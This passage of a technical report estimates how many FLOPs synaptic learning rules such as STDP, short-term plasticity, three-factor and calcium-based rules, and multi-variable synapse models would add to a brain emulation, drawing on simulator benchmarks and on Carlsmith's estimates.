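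| Rule | FLOPs when the sending neuron fires | FLOPs when the receiving neuron fires | FLOPs per spike through synapse, at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-based | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Weight-dependent, μ = 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Weight-dependent, μ between 0 and 1 | about 25 | about 25 | about 50 |
| Triplet, slow traces combined once per spike | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Triplet, slow traces recalculated at each synapse | 7 | 7 | 14 |

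### A worked example

Take 1e14 synapses, with the neurons on both sides firing once per second, and use the pair-based rule at 4 FLOPs per update.

Learning cost = 1e14 synapses × 2 updates per second × 4 FLOPs = 8e14 FLOP/s

The learning factor depends on what this is compared with:

| What signaling includes | Signaling cost, in FLOP/s | Learning factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP per spike through synapse | 1e14 | 9 |
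| The same, plus firing decisions with Izhikevich's model | 1.4e15 | 1.6 |
| 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse | 1e16 | 1.08 |

Learning takes the same number of FLOP/s in all three rows. That figure therefore applies to any other estimate with the same number of synapses and the same firing rates, but the learning factor doesn't.

The factor of 1.08 also combines a detailed model of transmission with one of the simplest models of learning. Someone who thinks a synapse needs 100 FLOPs to pass on a spike presumably thinks its internal details matter. Those details might also matter for learning, in which case 4 FLOPs per update would be too few.

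At 8e14 FLOP/s, STDP would take up four fifths of Carlsmith's overall figure of 1e15 FLOP/s. Over his full range of 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second, STDP would need between 8e13 and 8e15 FLOP/s.

A more careful program could reduce this considerably. If a neuron fires at random, once per second on average, there is about a 10 percent chance that it has fired in the last 100 milliseconds. If it hasn't, its trace is below 1 percent of the value it has right after a spike, and the update changes almost nothing. A program that kept a list of recently active neurons could skip about 90 percent of the updates. Learning would then need about 8e13 FLOP/s, and the factor of 9 would fall to 1.8. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because real neurons often fire in bursts or at the same time as their neighbours. Still, this is one way learning could need less than one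 FLOP per spike, the low end of Carlsmith's budget, even under a rule that responds to every spike.

### What the simple rule misses

The experiments behind STDP used regular pairings at low rates, and Bi and Poo's neurons were in a dish at room temperature. The timing window isn't just a product of those conditions, since Bi and Poo cite a 1998 study that found a similar one in the developing visual system of a living animal. But timing is only one of several factors that affect how a synapse changes.

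Synaptic change also depends on firing frequency. Khacef and colleagues describe experiments from 2001 in which strengthening and weakening both followed the timing rule at low frequencies, but at high frequencies synapses only became stronger, whatever the order of the spikes. The triplet rule was a response to such results. It adds 0 to 3 FLOPs per update, so the frequency effect alone hardly changes the estimate.

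The rule also varies between types of cell. In Bi and Poo's cultures, synapses onto inhibitory neurons, which lower the voltage of the cells they connect to, neither strengthened nor weakened. In part of an electric fish's brain, researchers found that the effect of spike order was reversed. A reversed rule takes just as much arithmetic. Synapses that don't follow the rule may take less, or may follow another rule whose operations nobody has counted.

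Short-term plasticity is missing altogether. Bi and Poo saw none, which they attributed to their slow stimulation, since short-term plasticity normally follows rapid firing. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues describe a standard model in which each spike uses up part of a synapse's resources, which then recover. A program can calculate the recovery all at once when the next spike arrives, as with a trace. Counting the operations in the equations gives about 13 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, including updates to the available resources and to the fraction that each spike uses. That is more than the 8 for STDP and would add 1.3e15 FLOP/s to the worked example. An estimate that already allows 10 or 100 FLOPs for transmission may include some of this.

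The receiving neuron's voltage is a bigger problem for the count. In experiments that Khacef and colleagues review, researchers held this voltage at a fixed level while the sending neuron fired. Synapses weakened if the voltage was slightly above its resting level and strengthened if it was higher, so lasting changes don't require the receiving neuron to fire. Even when spikes were always 10 milliseconds apart, the voltage could determine whether the synapse strengthened or weakened. Khacef and colleagues suggest that voltage might matter more than timing.

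Comparing a voltage with a threshold takes very little arithmetic, and a simulation already calculates the voltage to decide when the neuron fires. But a program can't calculate the voltage's recent values from one old value, as it can for a trace, because the voltage changes whenever any of the neuron's other synapses receives a spike. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues explain that a program can still wait for a spike to update weights if it stores the voltage history, but it may then have to look through that history for every spike at every synapse. If each update used the last 20 milliseconds of the history, with one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, it would take 40 more FLOPs, or 80 more per spike through a synapse. Learning would then take 88 FLOPs per spike instead of 8, close to the 100 at the top of Carlsmith's budget.

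## What does plasticity cost in real simulators and neuromorphic chips?

Pair-based STDP needs about 8 FLOPs per spike through a synapse. A program that runs the rule must also find each synapse in memory, read its weight, write the new weight back and keep the records that the rule depends on. A FLOP count omits this work, which can take longer than the arithmetic. The most direct way to measure everything plasticity adds is to run the same network on the same computer with plasticity on and then off.

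### Memory for each synapse

A plastic synapse takes up more memory than a fixed one, even when it is inactive. *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (Pastorelli, Capone and colleagues, 2019) describes DPSNN, a cortical simulator that uses 12 bytes for a synapse with a fixed weight. The identity numbers of the sending and receiving neurons take 4 bytes each, the weight takes 2, and the transmission delay and the type of synapse take 1 each. STDP adds 8 bytes, 4 for the time of the synapse's last spike and 4 for a running record of changes that the program applies to the weight once per simulated second.

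Their largest network had over 70 billion synapses, which take about 840 gigabytes at 12 bytes each. Plasticity would have raised this to 1.4 terabytes, but they kept it switched off in their tests and so did not measure its effect on speed. With the same layout, 1e14 synapses would take 1.2 petabytes with fixed weights and 2 petabytes with plastic ones.

Simple STDP can use almost no additional memory per synapse, instead of the extra 8 bytes. All of a neuron's outgoing synapses carry the same spikes, apart from their delays, so a program could store the time of the last spike once per neuron. The running record is specific to each synapse, but a program that changes the weight immediately doesn't need it.

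### Spikes in the receiving neuron

When a neuron fires, the computer has to find every synapse the spike will reach, so many simulators store a neuron's outgoing synapses next to each other. But STDP also changes a synapse when the receiving neuron fires, and that neuron's incoming synapses are scattered across the lists of thousands of sending neurons.

Scattered data are a particular problem for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* (Knight and Nowotny, 2018) explains that a GPU combines requests for neighbouring memory addresses into a single transaction where possible. This works well for a row of outgoing synapses but badly for incoming ones. Knight and Nowotny's simulator, GeNN, has a separate routine for the learning that happens when the receiving neuron fires. To find the right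 synapses, it builds a second index arranged by receiving neuron (Knight, Senk and Nowotny, 2025, *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks*).

NEST, a widely used simulator for spiking networks, postpones the work instead, as Stapmanns, Hahne and colleagues explain in *Event-based update of synapses in voltage-based learning rules* (2020). When a neuron fires, NEST adds the time to a history stored with that neuron but does not update the incoming synapses. When a spike next arrives at one of those synapses, NEST looks up what the receiving neuron has done since the synapse's previous spike and makes all the changes that are due.

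The delay doesn't affect the result, because the network uses a weight only when a spike arrives at the synapse. But it does reduce how often the program fetches synapses from memory. If both neurons fire at the same rate, the program fetches each synapse once per spike it carries instead of twice. The delay saves little arithmetic, because the program still has to apply every change.

### Rules that need the voltage history

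A neuron that fires once per second adds one entry per second to its spike history, so the history stays short. Some learning rules also depend on the receiving neuron's voltage, which changes at every time step. Stapmanns and colleagues compare three ways to run such rules. The table applies their formulas to one neuron simulated for one second in one-millisecond time steps. The neuron has 5,000 incoming synapses, each carrying one spike per second.

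| Method | Visits to synapses | Weight-change calculations | Changes to the stored history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update at every time step | 5 million | 5 million | 1,000 |
| Update at spikes, using the full history | 5,000 | 5 million | 1,000 |
| Update at spikes, using a compressed history | 5,000 | 1,000 | up to 5 million |

Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives cuts the number of updates by a factor of 1,000, but each update then requires 1,000 calculations to cover the time since the last one. Even at one FLOP per calculation, that is 1,000 FLOPs per spike, ten times the upper end of Carlsmith's range for learning.

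The third method processes each stretch of voltage once and shares the result among all the synapses. It works only for some rules, and only if the voltage takes equally long to affect every synapse. The program must keep an entry for each distinct time at which a synapse last received a spike, and update all these entries whenever a new spike arrives. Stapmanns and colleagues note that these updates often take less computation than calculating weight changes, and in their tests both methods that wait for spikes were significantly faster than updating at every step.

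Some voltage-based rules need only part of the voltage history. A rule that Clopath and colleagues proposed in 2010 strengthens synapses only around the times when the receiving neuron fires, so a program can skip most time steps. A rule by Urbanczik and Senn compares the voltage in a neuron's dendrites with the neuron's own firing. The difference between them never disappears, so the program has to process every time step. When Stapmanns and colleagues sampled the voltage only occasionally under this second rule, it ran about as fast as ordinary STDP. If the sampled version learns as well as the original, a count based on the full history greatly overstates the computation that learning requires.

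### The same network with and without STDP

In *Plastic Arbor*, Luboeinski, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) added plasticity to Arbor, a simulator for neurons with realistic branching shapes. They timed a test network of 32,768 neurons and 32.8 million synapses with and without plasticity. The neurons form rings of four that pass a spike around indefinitely. Each neuron also has about 1,000 random connections. In the basic version, these connections have zero weight, so the computer must deliver their spikes even though they don't affect any neuron. In the plastic version, the synapses on these connections follow an STDP rule.

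The simulations covered 0.2 seconds of activity and ran on a workstation with a 64-core processor. They also varied in how much the neurons branched. The program calculates a separate voltage for each section of a neuron, called a compartment, and neurons with more branches have more compartments.

| Compartments per neuron | Run time without STDP | Run time with STDP | Added time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
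| 1 | 6.11 s | 22.49 s | 16.4 s | 3.7 |
| about 45 | 8.68 s | 26.16 s | 17.5 s | 3.0 |
| about 1,600 | 85.75 s | 104.66 s | 18.9 s | 1.2 |

STDP makes the network of unbranched neurons almost four times slower and the most branched one only about 20 percent slower, but it adds nearly the same number of seconds to each. All three networks have the same synapses and learning rule, and differ only in how much computation it takes to simulate their neurons. The ratios hardly changed when Luboeinski and colleagues added a small GPU, at 3.7 for the unbranched neurons and 1.2 for the most branched. A measured slowdown, like the learning factor, therefore means little unless we know how much computation the signaling takes.

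The choice of software can affect run time more than plasticity does. CoreNEURON, an established simulator for detailed neurons, took 103.61 seconds to run the one-compartment network without plasticity, 4.6 times as long as Arbor took with STDP.

### Why run times and operation counts differ

The added time in Arbor is far longer than the arithmetic of STDP should take. Each neuron in the test fires every 20 milliseconds, so the synapses carry about 330 million spikes in 0.2 seconds. The 16.4 added seconds therefore amount to about 50 nanoseconds per spike. In that time, if all 64 cores were busy and each did only one operation per nanosecond, they could do 3,200 operations, while the rule needs 8.

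One possible explanation is time-stepping. Arbor's version of STDP describes the traces with continuous-time equations, and the test used steps of 0.025 milliseconds. If the program updates every synapse's traces at every step, it does so 800 times between one spike and the next. The 3,200 operations would then come to 4 per step, which is plausible, and most of the slowdown would come from work that an event-driven program could avoid.

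The test neurons also fire 50 times per second, versus 0.1 to 1 in Carlsmith's brain estimate. At the brain's rates, an event-driven program would do far less computation for learning, but a time-stepped program would do the same amount. The ratio of 3.7 therefore shouldn't be applied to a brain estimate.

Run times can also understate how much arithmetic a simulation does. Pastorelli and colleagues used double-precision (64-bit) numbers because moving spikes and accessing memory took most of the run time anyway. A processor that spends much of its time waiting for data can do more arithmetic without taking noticeably longer.

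DPSNN's memory layout gives a rough idea of how much data plasticity moves. To deliver a spike to a fixed synapse, the program reads 12 bytes. For a plastic synapse, it reads 20 bytes and writes at least 8 back. That is at least 2.3 times as much data in total, assuming the program handles all the learning in the same visit to the synapse. STDP increases the arithmetic much more, from 1 FLOP per spike to 9.

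At 1e14 spikes per second, the plastic synapses would need about 9e14 FLOP/s and 2.8e15 bytes per second of memory traffic, about three bytes per FLOP. Current processors can do many FLOPs in the time they take to fetch a byte from main memory. A computer with enough FLOP/s could therefore still be too slow to simulate the brain, even with fixed weights.

In *Distributed simulation of polychronous and plastic spiking neural networks*, Paolucci, Ammendola and colleagues (2013, updated 2014) timed each part of an earlier version of DPSNN with plasticity on, using a network of 100 million synapses on 32 processor cores. One part handled only long-term plasticity and took 9 percent of the time. Two others combined learning with signaling. One strengthened synapses and reset neurons after a spike, which took 10 percent, and the other weakened synapses and added up their currents, which took 19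 percent.

Learning therefore took between 9 and 38 percent of the run time, a slowdown of 1.1 to 1.6 times. The cores spent another 30 percent waiting for the slowest one. Excluding that wait, the slowdown is about 1.2 to 2.2 times. This is weaker evidence than an on-off test, because it is impossible to tell how the two mixed parts divide between learning and signaling.

Paolucci and colleagues also note that their program jumps around a long list to find a neuron's incoming synapses. They expect that hardware that stored those synapses together could easily speed up this step. Some of the time they measured is therefore due to the storage layout, and such hardware would not reduce the number of FLOPs the learning rule needs.

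Communication between processors took less than 2 percent of the time in this test. It can take a much larger share on large clusters, and Knight and Nowotny argue that delays in the network between machines ultimately limit a cluster's speed. STDP doesn't necessarily add to this traffic. NEST and DPSNN both store a synapse on the same machine as its receiving neuron, so the information needed for learning is either already there or arrives with the spike. On a cluster that spends most of its time sending spikes, plasticity could barely increase the running time even if it multiplied the arithmetic several times over.

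### Rewiring and other slow changes

Results for structural plasticity, the growth and loss of synapses, vary even more. In 2025, Knight and colleagues tested it on two models in GeNN. It took at most 0.5 percent of the training time in one model and about 90 percent of the simulation time in the other, where the full simulation took roughly ten times as long as the remaining work alone.

The first model learns to recognise hand gestures with 512 neurons in its main layer. It replaces weak connections with random new ones only after processing a batch of 512 examples in parallel, each lasting 18,456 time steps. This rewiring let networks with 5 percent of the possible connections match the accuracy of a fully connected one, and that level of sparsity made training up to eight times faster. Structural learning can therefore save much more computation than it uses.

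The second model forms an orderly map between two layers of up to 12,544 neurons each. It combines STDP with rewiring attempts every simulated millisecond. Most of the added time went into changing connections, especially rebuilding the index that STDP uses to find incoming synapses. GeNN rebuilt this index after every round of attempts, although only about half the rounds changed any connections. Knight and colleagues suggest skipping the unnecessary rebuilds and cite a newer way of running STDP on GPUs that doesn't need the index.

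Neither result is a reason to raise the estimate for the brain, because the brain's connections change so slowly that an emulation could rewire itself far less often than once per millisecond. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues explain that NEST already applies structural plasticity at intervals much longer than the time step for neurons, so it doesn't have to calculate and communicate possible connections at every step.

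The slow changes behind long-term memory also need few updates. Luboeinski and colleagues simulated a network of 2,000 neurons that learned a pattern and recalled it eight hours later. In between, their program stopped simulating spikes and took much longer time steps. The eight-hour simulation needed only 10 to 20 percent more steps than one with recall after ten seconds. It still took much longer to run, mainly because the program had to save the whole network's state when it switched between modes. The shortcut also assumes that no spikes affect the synapses during those hours, which would not be true of an active brain.

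### Energy on neuromorphic chips

SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic computer, meaning that its hardware is inspired by the brain. It has up to a million simple processor cores and a network designed to carry spikes. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (2019) compares several measurements of SpiNNaker's energy use per synaptic event. Two earlier studies found 20 and 110 nanojoules. In 2018, van Albada and colleagues found 5,900 nanojoules when they simulated a small piece of cortex with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. The simulation software NEST used 5,800 nanojoules per event on a conventional cluster.

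SpiNNaker's energy measurements thus differ by a factor of almost 300. The cortical model needed shorter time steps and denser connections than the machine's designers had planned for, so van Albada and colleagues put only 80 neurons on each core and ran the simulation 20 times slower than real time. Knight and Nowotny ran the same model on GPUs in 2018 and used up to 14 times less energy than either system. These differences come from how well each machine suits the model. Comparing two energy measurements can show how much of the energy goes to learning only if both use the same model and settings.

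Some neuromorphic hardware doesn't use arithmetic for signaling. BrainScaleS reproduces the behaviour of neurons with analog circuits, whose voltages change in a similar way to those of real cells. Its second version, BrainScaleS-2, also has a digital processor for plasticity. An engineer could measure how much time or energy that processor adds, but this wouldn't give a learning factor in FLOPs, because the analog signaling uses no FLOPs to compare with.

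## Do hidden variables inside the synapse raise the cost?

STDP uses traces stored for each neuron, so thousands of synapses can share each one. But a synapse also has a state of its own. Its supply of transmitter (the chemical it releases) runs down and recovers, calcium enters and leaves, and proteins switch one another on and off. Some of this affects how the synapse will change later without affecting the signal it passes on now. To represent it, a model needs hidden variables, which are numbers stored at each synapse in addition to the weight. The brain has at least 1e14 synapses, so even one hidden variable per synapse could take a lot of computation if the computer had to update it often.

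### Short-term plasticity

Each spike uses up some of a synapse's transmitter, so later spikes have less effect during rapid firing. At some synapses, calcium left over from earlier spikes also increases the fraction of the supply that each spike releases, which can make later spikes have more effect instead. The standard model has one variable for the supply and one for the fraction. A program needs to update them only when a spike arrives, which takes about 13 FLOPs per spike.

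Many synapses could share this work, because the two variables depend on the sending neuron's spikes and not on the receiving neuron. If a group of that neuron's synapses recover at the same rates, the program can do the calculation once for the group. Each synapse then needs only one multiplication to scale its weight. Carlsmith's best guess is that short-term plasticity takes at least a few FLOPs per spike through a synapse. He points out that 1e15 FLOP/s in total is enough for this only if synapses together carry fewer than about 3e14 spikes per second.

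The learning factor depends heavily on whether short-term plasticity counts as learning. Suppose each spike takes 1 FLOP for transmission, 13 for short-term plasticity and 8 for STDP, ignoring firing decisions. The total is 22 FLOPs per spike either way, but the learning factor is 22 if short-term plasticity is learning and 1.6 if it is signaling.

Under the definitions used so far, short-term plasticity is learning, because it changes the weight. For most purposes, though, it seems better to count it as signaling. Its effects disappear within seconds, so they can't store anything that a person will remember the next day. A brain without it would respond differently to the second spike of every burst, so someone who wanted to run a frozen brain would probably have to include it.

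### Eligibility traces

An animal that finds food may need to strengthen synapses that were active several seconds earlier. STDP can't do this alone, because its traces fade within about a tenth of a second. Khacef and colleagues explain how three-factor rules solve this problem. The spikes of the two neurons set an eligibility trace, which records how the weight would change. The weight changes only when a third factor arrives, such as a signal of reward, punishment or novelty, which the brain might deliver by releasing dopamine.

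With e as the eligibility trace and M as the strength of the third factor, a simple version is:

When either neuron fires: e → (e × decay) + the change that STDP would make

When the third factor arrives: w → w + M × e

This adds one hidden variable per synapse. Synapses can't share it, because it depends on the spikes of both neurons. If the third factor comes in brief pulses, the program needs 4 FLOPs each time a neuron fires, the same as for STDP, and another 4 per synapse for each pulse.

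Dopamine levels may instead vary continuously, so that the weight is always changing. Recalculating it every millisecond would take about 4 FLOPs per synapse per step, or 4e17 FLOP/s for 1e14 synapses. But the program can wait until the next spike at the synapse, because the eligibility trace only decays until then. The total weight change over that interval is the trace's starting value multiplied by a sum of the dopamine levels during the interval, each weighted by the fraction of the trace remaining at the time. All synapses exposed to the same dopamine can share one running total for this sum. The program updates the total every millisecond for a whole region of the brain, but uses it to update each synapse only at spikes. A complete update of a synapse takes about 9 FLOPs, or 18 per spike through the synapse.

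The saving depends on many synapses sharing the third factor, as they do when it is a chemical that spreads through the tissue. Anthony Zador, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, thought global signals might be very important to how a model works but wouldn't add much computation.

### Calcium-based rules

STDP describes when synapses change but not the chemistry that changes them. Calcium is a large part of that chemistry. Khacef and colleagues cite a 1995 finding that a single spike leaves a calcium trace that lasts about 100 milliseconds in the receiving neuron. A strong, rapid rise in calcium strengthens the synapse, while a modest, slow one weakens it.

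In a typical calcium-based rule, a spike in either neuron raises the synapse's calcium level, which then decays. The weight rises while calcium is above an upper threshold and falls while it is between that threshold and a lower one. At high firing rates, calcium from successive spikes builds up and stays above the upper threshold, which explains why synapses then strengthen whatever order the spikes come in.

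The rule needs one hidden variable, and it looks as if the program must compare that variable with the thresholds at every moment. It doesn't have to. If calcium starts at level c and decays exponentially with time constant τ, it falls to a threshold θ after this much time:

time above threshold = τ × ln(c / θ)

At each spike, the program can calculate how long calcium spent above each threshold and change the weight accordingly. If a logarithm takes ten operations, the update takes roughly 25 FLOPs, or 50 per spike through a synapse.

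Random noise makes this harder. Luboeinski and colleagues added noisy plasticity rules to their simulator Arbor. It advances these rules in small time steps and draws a new random number for each source of noise at every step. With one source per synapse and steps of a millisecond, 1e14 synapses would need 1e17 random numbers per second, before any other arithmetic. If the noise is added to a variable that decays at a fixed rate, a program can again skip ahead by replacing many small random shocks with one larger shock, whose average size is easy to calculate. This shortcut usually fails if the size of the shocks depends on the variable's current value.

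Some models also include proteins that synapses need for lasting change. *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* summarises the theory of synaptic tagging and capture, in which stimulation tags a synapse and the tag fades unless proteins arrive to make the change last. Only strong stimulation starts their production. The tag adds another hidden variable at each synapse, but the protein supply should add little to the total computation because it serves many synapses and changes slowly.

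### How new memories overwrite old ones

None of these rules protects what a synapse has already learned. Each synapse helps store many memories, so every new memory changes some of the weights that hold old ones. Synapses that are harder to change keep old memories longer but record new ones more weakly.

*Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) analyses how serious this is. In models from the 1980s, the number of memories a network could store was proportional to its size, but those models let synapses strengthen without limit, which real synapses can't do. Suppose each synapse can only be weak or strong. If synapses change easily, the number of memories grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses. If they are more rigid, it grows with the square root, so a network with 10,000 times as many synapses holds only 100 times as many memories.

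Their solution, published in 2016, gives each synapse a chain of variables that change at different speeds. They compare it to a row of beakers connected by tubes, where the liquid level in the first beaker represents the synaptic weight. Liquid is added to that beaker when the synapse strengthens and removed when it weakens, and it then flows between neighbouring beakers until their levels are equal. The later beakers are larger and have narrower tubes, so only part of each change reaches them, and it does so slowly. Liquid can also flow back, so the later beakers pull the weight towards the levels it has held over the long term.

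For the variable u in position k, the equation is:

C_k × (rate of change of u_k) = g_(k−1) × (u_(k−1) − u_k) + g_k × (u_(k+1) − u_k)

C_k is the size of beaker k, and g_k is the width of the tube to the next beaker. The first beaker has no neighbour before it and receives the weight changes instead.

The sizes of the beakers and tubes determine how many variables a synapse needs. If they are all identical, a memory's strength falls slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of its age, but storing many memories takes an unreasonable number of beakers. Benna and Fusi therefore merge the beakers in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which turns a chain of 31 into a chain of 5. Merging alone would make memories fade too fast, so they also halve the width of each successive tube, which restores the slow decay. The number of variables then grows only with the logarithm of how long a memory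 has to last, and the number of memories the synapses can store is almost proportional to the number of synapses.

### What the chain costs

One step of the chain takes about 5 FLOPs per variable, 2 for the flow through a tube and 3 to adjust the level in a beaker. Benna and Fusi show results for 4 to 10 variables per synapse, so a step would take 20 to 50 FLOPs. Covering a human lifetime would take somewhat more variables. Each is four times slower than the one before it, so if the first worked on a timescale of a second, the seventeenth would exceed 80 years.

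Carlsmith roughly estimates that modeling this kind of synapse takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as using one parameter per synapse, but marks this as very uncertain. Both ends of the range come from one experiment. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018) gave every parameter of an artificial neural network a chain of 30 variables. The computation for the chains is proportional to the number of variables, which suggests a factor of 30. But the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run as the ordinary version.

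The network alternated every 20,000 rounds between two simple games, balancing a pole on a cart and catching falling fruit. Ordinary networks learned to balance the pole, but after a period of catching fruit they relearned it with great difficulty or not at all. The network with chains relearned it quickly each time. A later review, *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), cites this as evidence that such synapses can reduce forgetting. But the benefit may not extend to harder problems. In early tests by Kaplanis and colleagues with larger networks on Atari games, the chains made it difficult to match the performance of ordinary networks.

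The small increase in run time is partly due to a shortcut. After each round, the network learned from 64 stored experiences, one after another, and the program then updated the chains once, with a step 64 times as long. If the chains caused all of the extra time, and the program had instead taken 64 separate steps at the same speed, the run would have taken 33 to 65 times as long as the ordinary version, which is more than Carlsmith's upper figure.

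The ratio compares two ways of learning, because the ordinary network was also learning, by gradient descent. It therefore doesn't show how much computation learning adds to a network with fixed weights.

Still, the shortcut worked, so the chain didn't need an update every time the weight changed. A program could go further and update each variable a quarter as often as the one before. The work for the whole chain would then be 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ..., which never exceeds 4/3 of the work for the first variable alone. The task also seems to have needed fewer than thirty variables. By the formulas that Kaplanis and colleagues used, the tenth variable already had a timescale longer than the whole training run. In a simpler experiment, where a program searched for a reward on a grid, three variables were enough to speed up relearning.

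A program can also skip ahead through the chain exactly. Because the equations are linear, the ten variables are equivalent to ten other numbers that each decay at a fixed rate, and the program can add these numbers to recover the weight. Each update takes about 4 FLOPs per variable, however much time has passed. With ten variables and two updates per spike, that is 80 FLOPs per spike through a synapse. Benna and Fusi also study a version in which each variable can take only a few values, because a synapse contains so few copies of some molecules, and the program rounds every variable at random after each step. The exact method doesn't work for that version, but the rounding represents a limitation of biological synapses, and a computer that can store more precise numbers has little reason to copy it.

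It isn't clear that the brain uses such a chain, since other models reduce overwriting without one:

- Roxin and Fusi (2013), in *Efficient Partitioning of Memory Systems and Its Importance for Memory Consolidation*, divide the memory into regions and move each memory from regions that change easily to regions that don't. Memories last longer in proportion to the number of regions.
- In *How Dendrites Affect Online Recognition Memory*, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of dendrites, with no change to the synapses.
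- Iatropoulos, Gerstner and Brea (2025), in *Two-factor synaptic consolidation reconciles robustness with pruning and homeostatic scaling*, represent each synapse as the product of only two numbers and reproduce experimental signs of long-term memory formation.

Moving memories between regions presumably requires neurons to fire. That firing would add to the signaling estimate, not to the number of variables at each synapse. *On-device synaptic memory consolidation using Fowler-Nordheim quantum-tunneling* takes another approach, relying on the physics of an electronic device to consolidate memories, which would need no FLOPs.

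### Are slow changes cheap?

The most common argument that learning takes little compute is that learning is slow. The clearest case is the replacement of synapses, which happens so rarely that each replacement could take millions of FLOPs without adding much to the total. Carlsmith extends the argument to other kinds of change. Building new receptors and ion channels takes resources, which probably limits how often a synapse can do it. If a change lasts for months, the synapse can't be reversing it every second. And some of the chemical signals involved have to diffuse through the cell, which takes seconds or longer.

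Rewiring would add little computation even if it is faster than the usual figures suggest. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that networks of neurons can rewire themselves over tens of minutes. If all 1e14 synapses rewired every 20 minutes, and each rewiring took 1,000 FLOPs, the total would be about 8e13 FLOP/s, which is less than one FLOP per spike at 1e14 spikes per second.

A better objection, which Carlsmith accepts, is Marblestone's point that a slow change can depend on fast computation. An eligibility trace, for example, responds to every spike even if no reward ever arrives. Another neuroscientist, Eve Marder, told Carlsmith that slow and fast processes in the brain interact, and that researchers separate them partly because their experiments and computers require it.

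So the timescale argument works for changes in which every step is rare, but not for slow changes that depend on fast events. Simulating those slow changes takes little computation only if a program can summarise the fast events in a few operations, and for the rules above it usually can.

### One update every millisecond

If a program can't summarise the events between spikes, it has to follow them step by step, which is the main way Carlsmith's learning budget could be too low. Suppose learning takes X FLOPs per synapse every millisecond. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the total is

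X × 1e17 to X × 1e18 FLOP/s

The table applies this to the four mechanisms, for 1e14 synapses that each carry one spike per second. The figures for three-factor rules and for the chain include STDP.

| Mechanism | Hidden variables per synapse | FLOPs per spike, updating only at spikes | FLOP/s, updating only at spikes | FLOP/s, updating every millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term plasticity | 2 | 13 | 1.3e15 | 2e17 |
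| Three-factor rule with continuous dopamine | 1 | 18 | 1.8e15 | 4e17 |
| Calcium-based rule without noise | 1 | about 50 | 5e15 | 5e17 |
| Chain of ten variables | 9, plus the weight | about 90 | 9e15 | 5e18 |

The total depends far more on when the program updates than on which mechanism it uses. If the program updates only at spikes, the total for the most complex mechanism is 7 times the total for the simplest. Updating every millisecond instead of only at spikes raises the total by a factor of 100 or more in every row.

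A program can skip from spike to spike if a formula gives the variable's new value from its old value and the elapsed time. Such formulas exist for variables that decay at a fixed rate and for any linear system, such as the chain. The method also requires that nothing else disturbs the variable between spikes, or that the disturbance is the same for many synapses, as with dopamine. This method doesn't work for the receiving neuron's voltage, or for most systems in which several variables affect one another nonlinearly, as when one protein activates another only above a certain concentration.

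Even then, the right time step may be longer than a millisecond. A chemical reaction that takes a second to complete might need only ten or twenty steps per second, which would reduce the total by a factor of 50 to 100.

### Do ion channels learn too?

Konrad Kording argues for a higher estimate of the brain's computing power because the brain may tune its many ion channels as well as its synapses. For a synapse to change in a helpful way, the brain has to work out how much that synapse contributed to the neuron's behaviour. If it can do that for synapses, it might do the same for ion channels. This argument doesn't depend on small time steps.

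However, a neuron could usefully adjust how many channels of each type it has in each part of the cell, so it probably makes more sense to count those settings than individual channels. A single channel is a protein that opens and closes, and thousands of them can be identical. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording* (2019) records his hunch that an accurate model would divide each neuron into hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces, each about ten microns long. With 100 to 1,000 pieces and, say, ten types of channel, a neuron would have 1,000 to 10,000 adjustable settings. It has about as many synapses, so the number of settings to learn would roughly double.

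His hunch has a much larger effect on signaling. If each piece needs its own Hodgkin-Huxley model, at 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond, then 1e11 neurons need 1e19 to 1e20 FLOP/s before any learning. If learning then takes 10 FLOPs per millisecond for each of the ten channel types in a piece, it adds 100 FLOPs to the 1,200, for a learning factor of 1.08. Learning would need 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP/s, which is well above what Carlsmith allows for it but still a small part of the total.

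Kording's view is therefore mainly a reason to raise the signaling estimate. He bases the view on a belief that neurons are very nonlinear. Carlsmith doubts this, and thinks even one Hodgkin-Huxley model per neuron is probably more detail than the brain's tasks require.

### A thousand FLOPs per synapse per second

David A. Dalrymple, a researcher who writes under the name davidad, argues for a high compute estimate that applies most directly to learning. He was replying on the social network X to a much lower guess. Both calculations assumed 1e14 synapses and 3e8 seconds, or about ten years, but the lower guess used about 1 FLOP per synapse per second and Dalrymple used about 1,000. The ten-year totals are therefore 3e22 FLOP for the lower guess and 3e25 for Dalrymple's. Dalrymple warned that his opinion might get counted twice, because Carlsmith had also interviewed him.

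Dalrymple said his figure would be a lot lower for inference alone. People usually dismiss the chemistry inside neurons because it's too slow to affect the signal passing through, but he pointed out that slowness is no reason to dismiss it for learning. He guessed that each compartment contains about ten variables that influence one another and change about 100 times per second, "in importantly nonlinear ways". Ten variables times 100 updates per second gives his 1,000.

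Dalrymple's figure assumes only one FLOP for each update of a variable. The chain of beakers needs 5, even though it is linear and connects each variable only to its neighbours. If each of ten variables depended on all the others, a single step could easily take 200 FLOPs, and the total would be 20,000 FLOPs per synapse per second. So if Dalrymple is right about the dynamics, his figure is probably too low.

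The part of his argument about dynamics is doubtful. One reason he gives is that STDP has complex timing on a scale of about 10 milliseconds. But a rule can be sensitive to 10-millisecond differences without needing 100 updates per second, and pair-based STDP takes only 8 FLOPs per spike. His argument holds only if the nonlinear chemistry between spikes affects what the synapse learns.

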